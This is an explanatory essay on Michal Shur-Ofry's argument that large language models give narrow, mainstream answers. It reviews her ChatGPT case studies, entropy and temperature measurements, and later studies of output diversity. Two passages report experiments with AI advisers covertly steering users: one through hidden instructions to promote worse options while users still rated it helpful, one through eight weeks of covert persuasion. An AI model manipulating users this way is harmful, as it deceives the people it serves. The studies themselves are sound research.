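# Michal Shur-Ofry on multiplicity as a governance principle for large language models

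## Who is Michal Shur-Ofry, and what does she mean by multiplicity?

Michal Shur-Ofry is an associate professor of law at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who works on intellectual property, technology and complex systems. Since 2023 she has argued that AI law and AI design should adopt a principle she calls multiplicity. Her argument concerns large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use it to answer questions and write.

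A large language model asked for the best television series will give a reasonable answer, perhaps *The Sopranos* or *Breaking Bad*, but it will give nearly the same answer to millions of people. In *מעבר לשקיפות* ("Beyond Transparency"), an article in Hebrew, Shur-Ofry recalls putting the question to ChatGPT through several users soon after its launch in late 2022. Every series in the replies was Anglo-American. In *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025), a Hebrew University press release on her work, she describes the worry as one of scale. If everyone gets "the same kind of mainstream answers", people may encounter fewer voices, narratives and cultures, and over time they may think of a narrower range of things.

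### What the principle asks for

The published article, *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* (2025), describes multiplicity as "exposing users, or at least alerting them, to the existence of multiple options, content ..." and "encouraging them to seek additional information".

The words "or at least" matter because they allow two readings. On the stronger reading, users see the alternatives themselves, so a chatbot would name Danish and Korean series next to the American ones. On the weaker reading, the chatbot would keep its original answer and add a notice that many other series exist. A developer could meet that requirement with one line of text that doesn't name any of them.

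Shur-Ofry thinks that simply knowing other answers exist has some value. Most people never get past the first page of Google results, she observes, but knowing that a search returned thousands of results makes them aware that there is much more material. An LLM's single paragraph gives no such hint, and a notice would restore it. In the 2023 draft of *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, Shur-Ofry expects exposure to other answers to help people see chatbots as "tools, rather than oracles". This is plausible, but the comparison with Google slightly overstates the value of a bare notice, which doesn't link to other answers as Google does. The weaker version therefore depends heavily on encouraging users to look further, and on their doing so.

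The definition doesn't say how many alternatives there should be or who picks them. The Hebrew wording makes explicit that they are alternatives beyond the model's defaults. Shur-Ofry is concerned with what people receive when they don't know to ask for something else, so a user who asks for Turkish crime series and gets them has no complaint. She also leaves open how strongly the principle should bind AI providers. In *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory*, Shur-Ofry (2025) writes of "obligating–or incentivizing" them, which would cover anything from a binding rule to a reward for good behaviour.

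The principle applies to questions with many acceptable answers. In the 2023 draft, Shur-Ofry describes these as questions with no "precise, mathematical" right answer and some room for discretion. Her examples are requests about recipes, television series and historical figures.

This also separates her concern from the more familiar one about misinformation. An appendix to the draft collects ChatGPT's errors, including a miscounted sentence, invented scientific references, and a passage about Multivac, the all-knowing computer in Isaac Asimov's stories, that Asimov never wrote. A perfectly accurate model would make none of these mistakes but could still point everyone to *The Sopranos*. She uses ChatGPT as her example throughout, but she means the argument to apply to LLMs in general and, "to a certain extent", to other generative AI such as image generators.

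The line between the two kinds of question is blurrier than her examples suggest. History, one of her main subjects, involves both. A chatbot explaining the bombing of Hiroshima must deal with its date, which has one correct answer, and its meaning, which doesn't. Shur-Ofry points out that the bombing holds a different place in Japanese collective memory than in American. In her 2025 essay on collective memory (the past as a group remembers it), she treats accurate facts as a base on which different communities build different narratives. Multiplicity applies to the narratives, so using it would require judging, for each question, which parts are matters of fact.

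### From copyright to chatbots

The *About* page on Shur-Ofry's website lists a law degree and a doctorate from the Hebrew University and a master's from University College London. Before joining the Hebrew University faculty in 2013, she was a partner in an Israeli law firm, where she headed the intellectual property practice. The university's page *Michal Shur-Ofry* also lists a visiting affiliation with New York University's Information Law Institute and a book in progress for Cambridge University Press, *Law and Complexity: An Introduction*.

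Much of the multiplicity argument grew out of Shur-Ofry's work on copyright, particularly on why some works become much more popular than others. In *More on IP and Innovation*, she summarizes her papers and calls success "a network phenomenon", in which people choose what others around them have chosen and a few works collect most of the attention. *Popularity as a factor in copyright law* (2009) used network science to examine how copyright should treat those popular works. A later chapter, *Copyright, complexity, and cultural diversity: A skeptic's view* (2012), examined cultural concentration and its implications for copyright.

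This older research complicates Shur-Ofry's argument because it shows that people favour the popular even without machines. She concedes this in the Hebrew article, but answers that human choices also have a long tail of items that only a few people pick. When she compared these choices with ChatGPT's default answers, the answers had almost no such tail.

Her view of how information systems affect their users comes from *Databases and Dynamism* (Shur-Ofry, 2011), where she argued that whoever builds a database also sets up relations and hierarchies between the pieces of information in it, and that these influence how people see the world, usually without their noticing. On her account, even the Yellow Pages do this. Until then, legal scholars had mostly treated databases as warehouses of facts. In 2023 she applied the same idea to LLMs and called them "meaning-making sites". She also borrowed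 the phrase "universe of thinkable thoughts" from writing on legal research, and used it for the range of ideas that an information system makes available to its users. Robert Berring and Daniel Dabney had used versions of the phrase to discuss how legal indexes shape what lawyers find, and through that the law itself. An LLM is fairly similar to a legal index, because in both somebody decides what goes in and how it comes out, and the user sees little of either decision.

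Shur-Ofry used the word "multiplicity" in a title as early as 2016, in a comment on the copyright scholar Abraham Drassinower's book about copying.

Shur-Ofry came to AI through her work with the legal scholar Guy Pessach. In 2018 they wrote about copyright law's effect on the collective memory of the Holocaust. *Robotic Collective Memory* (Shur-Ofry and Pessach, 2020) then examined technologies that combine AI, visualization and social robots to present the past in conversation. Their case study was New Dimensions in Testimony, a project that lets visitors put questions to recorded Holocaust survivors. They proposed treating those who mediate collective memory through AI as "memory fiduciaries", with legal duties towards their users, and in 2023 she extended the idea of fiduciary duties to the providers of LLMs. This is a large extension, because a chatbot will talk about anything, while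 an exhibit of testimony has one subject and an institution that is responsible for it.

### The texts, 2023 to 2025

She discussed these ideas at a Hebrew University roundtable on chatbots in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, and posted the draft of *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* later that year. The paper's evidence is three small case studies with ChatGPT, on nineteenth-century figures, television series and cooking instructions.

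A fuller test, *Growing a Tail*, followed in November 2024. Shur-Ofry wrote it with Bar Horowitz-Amsalem of the Hebrew University and two computer scientists from the Technion, Adir Rahamim and Yonatan Belinkov. They compared several models' answers with people's and tested ways to make the models' answers more varied. The revised version cites work from 2025, so it dates from that year or later.

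Shur-Ofry's Hebrew article on Israel's AI policy appeared in 2025, on pages 179 to 213 of volume 8 of the Israeli journal *Law, Society & Culture*, titled *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. The volume's contents page and Hebrew University's list of her publications both give that year. She cites the November 2024 paper and lists the Indiana article as forthcoming, so she finished the Hebrew article between the two. In its English abstract, *Beyond Transparency*, she argues that narrow output may matter more in Israel because of the country's language, culture and society. Israeli culture belongs to a small group by world standards, and a model's output can easily leave it out.

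The final version of the main article appeared in the *Indiana Law Journal* in 2025 (volume 100, number 4, pages 1527 to 1565). The essay on collective memory came out that September.

Shur-Ofry's definition of multiplicity barely changed between the 2023 and 2025 abstracts, with "contents" becoming "content". Her framing changed more. In 2023 she began with the debate about false and misleading output, then argued that LLMs affect perceptions even when their output is reliable. In 2025 she begins with their tendency to produce mainstream content. The 2025 abstract omits the ChatGPT case studies, but they are still in the article, since the university's press release retells two of them. She also replaced "adverse societal effects" with "systemic harms", which build up across society without a clear injury to any one person. The Hebrew article contrasts algorithmic discrimination, which injures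 a specific person, with posts claiming that the Earth is flat, which give no one a clear injury to sue over.

Her account of the remedies changed as well. Both abstracts include multiplicity by design, meaning features built into a model or its interface that show users alternatives or signal that they exist. Both also include the second AI opinion, an answer to the same question from a different model. In the 2025 abstract she ties second opinions to "fostering diversity within the LLMs market" and gives users' AI literacy a sentence of its own. Both ideas were already in the introduction to the 2023 draft, but the emphasis has shifted from what one chatbot does towards the market around it and the person using it. In the 2023 abstract she also promised to discuss legal frameworks that could accommodate the principle. She leaves this out of the 2025 abstract, which is therefore vaguer about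 what the law should require of a particular company.

### Other things called multiplicity

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, also used the word "multiplicity" in 2017, but for diverse groups of people and machines working together on problems. He offered it as a more hopeful picture than the "singularity", the idea that machines will overtake people. His use of the word has little to do with how varied a machine's answers are.

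Shur-Ofry is concerned with questions that have no single right answer, to which a large language model keeps giving the same few answers. This is nearly the opposite of what multiplicity usually means in machine learning, where several models are equally accurate overall but disagree about individual cases. For example, two credit-scoring models might each classify 90% of borrowers correctly, but one turns down an applicant whom the other would accept. The applicant will either repay or not, so there is a right answer, and the decision seems to depend on which model the bank happened to pick.

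Her concern is closer to "algorithmic monoculture", a term Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used in 2021 to describe many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. Shur-Ofry calls the two phenomena similar but not identical. Kleinberg and Raghavan wrote about decisions, such as whom to hire, while she writes about what people get to see.

### How developers train a language model

Most LLMs are neural networks, which consist of many simple units arranged in layers and connected to each other. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers begin by feeding the network web pages, Wikipedia, scientific databases, social media posts and other text. The network predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the weights slightly to make a better guess more likely. Nobody has to label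 the text, because it already contains the correct next word.

After a vast number of repetitions, the weights capture which words tend to follow which. The model then writes several answers to the same request, and human raters rank them. Developers use the rankings to train another model, the reward model, whose scores steer the LLM towards the kind of answers raters preferred. When a user asks a question, the LLM calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At a low temperature the LLM nearly always picks the most likely word, and as the temperature rises it picks less likely words more often.

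Shur-Ofry's description of training changed between her texts. In the 2023 draft, she presents it as supervised learning, with close human involvement "at least during the initial stages". In the Hebrew article, the model learns from raw text by itself and raters come in afterwards, which better describes how developers make chatbots. People still choose the texts and rank the answers, but the raw text has more influence than in the earlier account. The model can name *The Sopranos* more often than *The Bridge*, the Scandinavian series she offers as a counterexample, just because the words "best television series" appear more often near the first title, even if no rater prefers it.

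## Why does she expect chatbots to narrow people's view of the world?

Shur-Ofry's prediction depends on three claims: language models favour popular answers, their users are unusually ready to accept those answers, and society loses something when millions of people do so for years. Each claim needs its own evidence, because someone could accept the first and still doubt the other two.

### Why the answers lean towards the popular

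In the 2023 draft of *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, Shur-Ofry attributes the models' slant to their training text, their method of prediction and the people who build them. She presumes that most of the text is in English, which would favor the English-speaking world. In the Hebrew article, she assumes slightly more broadly that most digitized material comes from Western countries. Both claims are plausible, but she presents them as assumptions rather than measurements.

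A model trained mainly on Chinese text would presumably give different answers, but it would still tend towards whatever its texts mention most often. Shur-Ofry therefore treats this tendency as a feature of next-word prediction itself. In the Hebrew article she doubts that more representative training data would remove it.

Word frequency explains which series comes first, but it doesn't explain why nearly all the others disappear. A model that named each series as often as people praise it would still name *The Bridge* sometimes, though less often than *The Sopranos*. Over a million conversations, the rarely named series would add up to a long tail. A low temperature setting is part of the reason they disappear. Recent research also points to post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant.

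Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They gave 13 of these copies 15 kinds of task, including summaries, stories and contested questions, then collected 16 answers to each request and measured how much they differed in meaning. The finished assistants' answers had only 34% to 38% as much variety as the raw model's. For stories, the raw model's 16 answers amounted to about seven distinct ones, and the finished assistants' to fewer than three.

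The assistants lost variety at different stages of training. One assistant, which reasons step by step before it answers, lost 62% of the variety when it learned to imitate examples written by just two other AI models. It lost only another 4 percentage points in preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that a judge ranked higher. The ordinary assistant, which learned from a broader set of examples, lost 38% at the imitation stage and a further 23 points in preference training. Versions that skipped both stages and learned only by trial and reward kept 93%.

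In this family of models, post-training removed almost two-thirds of the variety, and much of the loss seems to depend on whose answers the developers chose to copy. This supports Shur-Ofry's view that developers' decisions shape the output, but weakens her claim that the narrowing is built into next-word prediction. She also describes the judgments as coming from human trainers who rank answers, whereas Olmo 3's developers relied heavily on answers from other AI models.

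Karouzos and colleagues measured how similar repeated answers were, not how popular they were, so sixteen varied answers could still all name American series. The models they tested were also fairly small, and larger ones may differ. Both causes probably contribute, with word frequency determining which answers are most likely and post-training removing most of the others.

Developers have reasons to accept the narrowing. On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost variety was mistaken answers. An AI judge also preferred the finished assistants' stories to the raw model's more than 97% of the time. A developer who judges stories one at a time will see an improvement, because the sameness only shows across many stories.

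### Why users might accept the answers

Shur-Ofry concedes that every medium gives its users a selective picture. Television shows viewers formulaic programmes, social media platforms surround people with others who agree with them, and Google ranks websites partly by popularity, which makes the popular ones more popular. She thinks large language models differ in degree, because several of their features together make users especially likely to trust and rely on them. She calls this the Multivac effect, after Asimov's computer.

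One of these features is the distance between the answer and its sources. A search engine sends people to pages where they can see authors disagree, while an LLM blends what it has learned into a new paragraph. Shur-Ofry contrasts this with the Facebook thread from her television case study, where anyone who read the first few replies could see that there were more than 12,000 others.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, make a similar argument about words and symbols with several legitimate meanings. They suggest that people are less likely to think over a model's polished answer than another person's, and more likely to treat it as final. In one of their examples, a Khan Academy chatbot is asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby* and replies that it stands for a yearning for the past and a hope of reunion with Daisy. This gives students a settled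 meaning for a symbol they might have argued about. The example is good, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often people take such answers as final.

The premise about distance holds less well now than the others. Shur-Ofry began writing when ChatGPT gave no sources, and chatbots now often search the web and link to what they find. In the Hebrew article she notes that some models had started to do this, but calls the changes far from comprehensive. Links show users that there is more to read, but they help less than a page of search results because they usually lead to pages that support the answer rather than to a rival answer. If most people never get past the first page of Google, as Shur-Ofry says, many will probably not open a chatbot's links either. A chatbot that draws on the top search results will also inherit the search engine's bias toward popular sites.

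Users also can't see the judgments behind an answer, and even the developers can't fully trace how a model reached it. An experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues suggests that people are bad at noticing when an adviser is biased. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, yet 76% to 87% of participants called them helpful. People who miss deliberate steering will probably also miss a mild bias towards famous television series. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to ordinary chatbots, because these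 advisers were set up to mislead.

Shur-Ofry also describes two habits of mind that can lead people to trust chatbots. The first is automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine produces, which she thinks is stronger when the machine sounds confident and can answer anything. Her example is Frank Pavich, who searched databases for a film he knew didn't exist after seeing AI-generated images of it. The second is anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to machines. People say "please" and "thank you" to ChatGPT, and she expects this sociable relationship to increase their trust.

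*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI, but a large language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people regarded an AI's position as fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

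Tomaino's finding supports Shur-Ofry's expectation that users will defer to chatbots, but it casts doubt on part of her explanation. The label "AI" made participants easier to influence, so a chatbot that seemed more human might have met more resistance. The finding also complicates her hope that people who see chatbots as tools will be less in awe of them, because participants gave way more easily when they thought they were dealing with a machine.

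### How the effect could grow

Shur-Ofry expects the influence of LLMs to grow over time. People post text from LLMs on the web, developers collect it to train the next models, and answers that were already common become more common. She calls the result "AI echo-chambers". In the Hebrew article she quotes a similar warning from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that AI systems could entrench worldviews and make them harder to challenge.

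Some evidence supports this. A 2024 study by Shumailov and others, cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that rare items progressively disappear when models learn from text that earlier models wrote. The Olmo 3 results also show that the loop can occur without the web, because developers deliberately train new models on existing models' answers.

But the loss of variety can be partly reversed. Olmo 3's developers built the ordinary assistant on an early version of the reasoning model, which had already lost most of its variety. Training on a wider range of sources then restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. A feedback loop therefore seems to be a real risk, but its strength depends on what other data developers use in training.

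### The reply about personalisation

One objection is that chatbots can adapt to each user. If a model learns that someone likes Scandinavian crime drama, it can recommend *The Bridge*, and different people will get different answers.

Shur-Ofry replies that each user would still see a single answer, and that the Scandinavian recommendation would hide the other options just as recommending *The Sopranos* did. Personalisation may also repeat what people already like and could make them less open to anything else. She draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Gingerich, who argued that personalised recommendations may offer "superficial diversity" but are unlikely to provide the "deep diversity" that challenges a person's views.

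Shur-Ofry worries both that each person sees too little and that everyone sees the same thing. Personalising chatbots' answers does little about the first problem but could reduce the second. In her essay on collective memory, she argues that a market with several models would help even if each person used only one or two of them, because different users would get somewhat different accounts of the past. By the same reasoning, personalisation has some value, at least where it does more than echo a user's existing taste.

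She also doubts that competition alone will fix the problem. Developers would have to make a deliberate effort to offer more variety, and she cites research on older media suggesting that exposure to formulaic content increases demand for it. If that holds for chatbots, users accustomed to mainstream answers will not ask for other kinds, and developers will have little commercial reason to provide them.

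### What society might lose

Shur-Ofry asks why it matters if a chatbot recommends a series as good as *The Sopranos*. She answers with research on exposure diversity, which is the variety of content people actually encounter rather than the variety that exists, so a Danish series that nobody hears about does not add to it. She argues that contact with unfamiliar works and opinions helps people form their own values, makes them more tolerant and protects against extremism. She draws here on John Stuart Mill's defence of difference and on later theorists of democracy such as Jürgen Habermas and Seyla Benhabib.

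She expects chatbots to harm culture by drawing more attention to famous works, while niche works lose the little they had. This is the easiest of her predictions to believe, since a recommendation directly affects what people watch.

In her argument about collective memory, Shur-Ofry also notes that groups use a shared past to build their identity, and that minorities in particular may remember events differently from the majority. If models give the majority's version by default, the other versions become harder to find. She adds that for some events people need original documents, not summaries. She cites the historian Saul Friedländer, who wrote that the Holocaust was so extreme that people struggle to grasp it as something that really happened. Letters, photographs and testimony can help people grasp it, but a chatbot's summary keeps readers away from them. She also points out that people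 are used to learning about the past from museums and archives, which exist to preserve it, and may extend the same trust to companies that have other priorities.

Her claim that narrower views lead to intolerance and weaker democracy is the least well supported. Most of the research she relies on is about television, the press and social media, or about what democracy needs in principle. Some of it could also count against her claim. Critics of social media echo chambers usually complain that groups no longer share enough facts and references, and a chatbot that gives everyone similar answers might supply some. Shur-Ofry could respond that shared references are only useful if minorities appear in them. Even so, uniformity and polarisation are different problems, so evidence about one doesn't establish the other.

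All these harms depend on LLMs becoming a main source of information. People who ask a chatbot to recommend a TV series, but also talk to their friends, read reviews and browse a streaming service, will still come across many alternatives.

### Why Israel might lose more

In the Hebrew article, Shur-Ofry argues that Israel is especially exposed. Most of its cultural life takes place in languages other than English, including Hebrew, Arabic, Russian, Amharic and Yiddish. Its population is also small, so even if developers included every digitized Israeli text, they would make up a tiny share of the training data.

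She adds that Israeli culture's share of the default answers may be even smaller than its share of the training text, because models favour what is frequent. If 1% of the text on a subject favours an Israeli work and 60% favours an American one, a model that always gives the most likely answer will never mention the Israeli work. Minority cultures within Israel would fare even worse.

Her example is Theodor Herzl, the founder of modern political Zionism, who did not appear in the models' default answers about important people of the nineteenth century. When she and her colleagues asked Twitter users the same question, the replies included Herzl and several Asian leaders. Asking the models in Hebrew might not help much. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research in which LLMs named the same small set of prominent figures across languages.

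Shur-Ofry adds that Israel has made preserving its cultures a national goal through a series of laws and government decisions. She cites Edna Harel Fisher, who argued that in a "melting pot" society, recognizing different groups' cultures encourages tolerance, belonging and trust. Shur-Ofry's argument is convincing about what the models will leave out, but less so about how much Israelis will lose, because they also have schools, newspapers and television in their own languages. A Dane or an Estonian could make nearly the same argument.

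### What happens to people who use chatbots

The evidence that LLMs narrow their users' output is strongest for writing. Karouzos and colleagues cite two 2024 studies. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote with the help of post-trained models produced less varied content, and Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT came up with ideas that were less distinct from one another. Both findings concern what real users produce while using the tool, and they don't show that the same people think more alike afterwards.

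Comparisons between human and AI essays are weaker evidence because they show what would happen if people handed over the writing completely. Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column about judges who use AI to help write their decisions, reports a set of studies in which the human essays collectively had two to eight times as much creative content as the AI ones. A judge who edits an AI draft would presumably fall somewhere in between.

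Chatbots can also change people's choices. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, ran a randomized trial with about 4,000 Americans. Some received information about past inflation, some talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances, some did both, and a control group did neither. The AI generally advised people to cut back. Its advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it did little to change their understanding of economics or the stories they told about inflation.

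This result gives Shur-Ofry's argument mixed support. Giving many people similar advice affected what they did, which fits her worry about recommendations. Their view of the world hardly changed, although five minutes is very little time to change it.

To support her claim about beliefs, she cites early findings by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) that writing with "opinionated" language models affected users' views. A more recent eight-week experiment points towards a small effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.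 Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This result should lower expectations that chatbots will quietly change people's politics, but it doesn't test Shur-Ofry's claim. The covert chatbot pushed one side of one issue, while she worries about options that never come up. The experiment measured which side people took, not how many positions they knew about. The comparison group also used a chatbot, so any narrowing that ordinary chatbots cause would have affected both groups and wouldn't show up as a difference between them. A direct test would need to include a group that used no chatbot and count how many series, historical figures or points of view people could think of after months of ordinary use.

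## How narrow are the answers when they are measured?

### The first tests with ChatGPT

Shur-Ofry made her first measurements in December 2022 and January 2023, as she describes in the 2023 draft of *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*. She had 40 people in Israel ask the chatbot for the three most important people of the nineteenth century, half in their own words and half in hers. The 40 replies named only 13 different people. Abraham Lincoln, Napoleon, Queen Victoria and Charles Darwin each appeared in most replies, while the other nine, such as Ada Lovelace and Frederick Douglass, appeared less often.

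In a second test, 26 people asked ChatGPT for the best television series of the past twenty years. It gave each person a list, and the 211 picks in these lists covered only 21 series. Shur-Ofry compared them with a Facebook thread in which a popular Israeli journalist had asked followers for their favourites. The first 211 picks in the thread from the same twenty years covered 82 series, 26 of which were not Anglo-American.

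Shur-Ofry acknowledges that this comparison is uneven. The thread was mostly in Hebrew, while the questions to ChatGPT were in English. People in the thread could also see earlier replies, which she thinks would have pulled them towards the same series, so independent answers might be even more varied. But people may also skip a series that someone else has already named, which would make the thread look more varied than its members' tastes are. She says the tests were too small to support general statistical conclusions and offers them as illustrations.

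A smaller comparison avoids some of these problems. The 26 people had named their own favourites before they asked ChatGPT, and their 28 picks covered 18 series. ChatGPT's first 28 picks covered 11. This gap is much narrower, but the method favoured ChatGPT. ChatGPT's replies averaged about eight series each, so its 28 picks came from only three or four replies, and a single reply doesn't normally repeat a series.

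Shur-Ofry gives a cooking example rather than a count. She asked for a kosher cheeseburger recipe, and since kosher cooking doesn't mix meat and dairy, ChatGPT suggested non-dairy cheese. It offered a veggie burger only when she asked for other options. ChatGPT could produce the alternative, but a user who stopped at the first answer wouldn't have seen it.

### Entropy, with an example

*Growing a Tail*, her later paper with three colleagues, reports a more systematic test. Between July 2023 and February 2024, the researchers asked eight models to list three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. They put each question to each model ten times, which gave about 30 "votes" per model for each question. For a human baseline, they posted the questions on one author's X account, asked people not to use search engines or language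 models, and counted the first ten replies to each.

The simplest measure is the number of different answers among the votes. The researchers also calculated entropy, which also reflects how evenly the votes are spread. Entropy, in bits, is the sum of −p log₂ p over all the answers, where p is each answer's share of the votes.

If a model names Lincoln, Darwin and Marx in all ten replies, each gets a third of the votes and the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. This is the minimum for a model that lists three different people per reply. If all 30 names are different, the entropy is log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, which is the maximum. On X, one person gave one name instead of three, so there were 28 votes for 25 different people. Their entropy is about 4.6 bits, the human score in the paper.

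Bits are hard to picture, but 2 raised to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally common answers that would produce the same score. The human score of 4.6 bits is equivalent to about 24 equally common names. Six of the models averaged 2.1 bits on this question, equivalent to just over four. (The published scores for repetitive models are slightly higher than a hand calculation would give, because the researchers added a small amount for every answer that a model could have given but didn't.)

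### Raising the temperature

The researchers reached those six models through a programmers' connection that let them set the temperature, and they started at 0.3. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model would choose *The Sopranos* 60% of the time, *Breaking Bad* 30% and *The Bridge* 10%. To find the probabilities at another temperature, one raises each number to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales them so that they add up to 100%. At 0.3, *The Sopranos* rises to about 91%, *Breaking Bad* falls to 9%, and *The Bridge* gets 0.2%, or roughly one answer in 430. The entropy falls from 1.30 bits to 0.46. (A real model repeats this for each word or piece of a word, but the effect is similar.)

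A low temperature can therefore remove most of the long tail by itself. The researchers chose 0.3 for these six models, so the starting scores may make the models look narrower than they were in ordinary use. However, the other two models, GPT-4 and Gemini, ran on their normal chat pages at their developers' temperature settings and were nearly as repetitive, averaging 5.0 different historical figures, 6.5 series and 5.5 cities.

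The researchers then tried three ways to get more variety: raising the temperature to 1, adding the words "answer from diverse perspectives" before or after the question, and pooling several models' answers. The table gives the number of different answers for the six adjustable models.

| | Historical figures | Television series | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average for one model (about 30 votes)** | | | |
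| Temperature 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| Temperature 1 | 7.8 | 11.0 | 9.8 |
| "Diverse perspectives" before the question | 5.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| "Diverse perspectives" after the question | 6.7 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| Temperature 1 and the words after the question | 13.3 | 17.5 | 13.6 |
| **Six models pooled (about 180 votes)** | | | |
| Temperature 0.3 | 10 | 17 | 14 |
| Temperature 1 and the words after the question | 37 | 66 | 41 |
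| **Ten people on X (28 to 30 votes)** | 25 | 25 | 27 |

Raising the temperature nearly doubled the variety. The extra words helped less, and had almost no effect when they came before the question about television. Together, the two changes roughly tripled the number of different figures and series, more than the sum of their separate effects. The models on average still gave only about half to two-thirds as many different answers as the people did.

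The extra variety reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers counted mistakes such as placing Shakespeare in the nineteenth century or naming a film as a series, and the average error rate never went above 3%. These were easy questions, though, and correctly naming an obscure nineteenth-century chemist is much harder than naming another American president.

### How much the comparison with people shows

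The abstract of *Growing a Tail* reports that a combination of these measures brought the models up to human levels of diversity. That result depends on pooling the models, and the pool had 180 votes, compared with 30 in the human sample. A larger sample can contain more different answers and has a higher maximum entropy, about 7.5 bits for 180 votes compared with 4.9 for 30. Despite this advantage, the pooled models exceeded the human entropy score only for television. GPT-4 and Gemini pooled together had twice as many votes as the people but never gave as many different answers. The researchers acknowledge that the pooled results don't show that any single model is diverse.

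The human baseline is also weak. Ten followers of an academic's X account don't represent people in general, and they could read one another's replies. When the researchers later looked at a few more replies to each question, 21 of the 30 additional answers were new, which suggests that a bigger sample would have widened the gap. But these replies came from the same threads, so they don't make the sample more representative.

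A more basic objection is that the study compares ten people with one model asked ten times. A person asked to name three good series on ten different days would probably repeat themselves too. The researchers reply that ten users who ask one model do receive ten nearly identical answers, so the comparison roughly matches real use. I think that is right for Shur-Ofry's purpose, because she is worried about what a whole population sees. But the results provide little evidence about whether a model has a narrower outlook than any one person.

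The results support Shur-Ofry's argument least on the content of the extra answers. With a higher temperature and the extra words after the question, the share of women among the six models' historical figures rose from 17% to 30%, but the share of non-Western figures rose only from 9% to 12%. The share of television series from outside the United States, Canada and Britain rose from 0% to 3%. The average number of countries represented among the cities rose more, from 5 to 11. A user would therefore have heard of many more television series, but nearly all of them in English. The higher temperature and extra words would hardly ever bring up the Danish and Korean series that Shur-Ofry gives as examples.

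### What newer models do

All eight models are now several generations old. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) tested 105 models released over about five years, including some from autumn 2026. He used 96 requests of the form "Name a tree", usually sending each one to a model eight times, and asked for one-word replies. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the replies. When he asked for any word, 46% of the replies were "serendipity".

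For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students who had listed examples around 2004. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, compared with 36% for the students' first answers. About 14% of students listed "orange" first when asked for a fruit, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were "orange".

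Parikh also ran a version that gave each model one vote, the same as each person. This largely answers the objection about repeated questions. The most common answer still got 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the people's. The models' votes were as varied as if they had been split evenly among 2.2 answers, compared with 8.9 for the people's.

This is much better evidence than ten replies on X, and it supports Shur-Ofry's central claim about narrow answers. But the students had a slightly different task, which was to list as many examples as they could, and an answer like "oak" does little harm to anyone's view of the world. People's answers can also be narrower than the models'. When asked for a country, two-thirds of the students named the United States, which appeared only twice in the models' 820 answers. The rest were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others.

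The census also complicates her explanation that models repeat whatever is most frequent. In only 14 of the 96 categories was the models' top answer also the category's most common word in general use. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models almost never chose it as their vegetable. Her explanation could still hold, because a word's overall frequency differs from how often it appears in a particular context, but a simple word count won't predict the answers.

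Parikh found no overall trend over time once he separated small models from large ones. Successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers, while several of the latest Claude models gave less conventional ones.

### The dispute about the "hivemind"

Different models also give similar answers. In Parikh's census, mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers that weren't ketchup. Someone who consults a second chatbot may therefore not get a different view.

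The best-known claim of this kind comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study led by Liwei Jiang. Her team asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and re-examined answers that Jiang's team had shared from 43 models.

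They found that one metaphor for time dominated and the others were rare. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the older ones, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older ones. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it was a favourable example for Jiang's argument.

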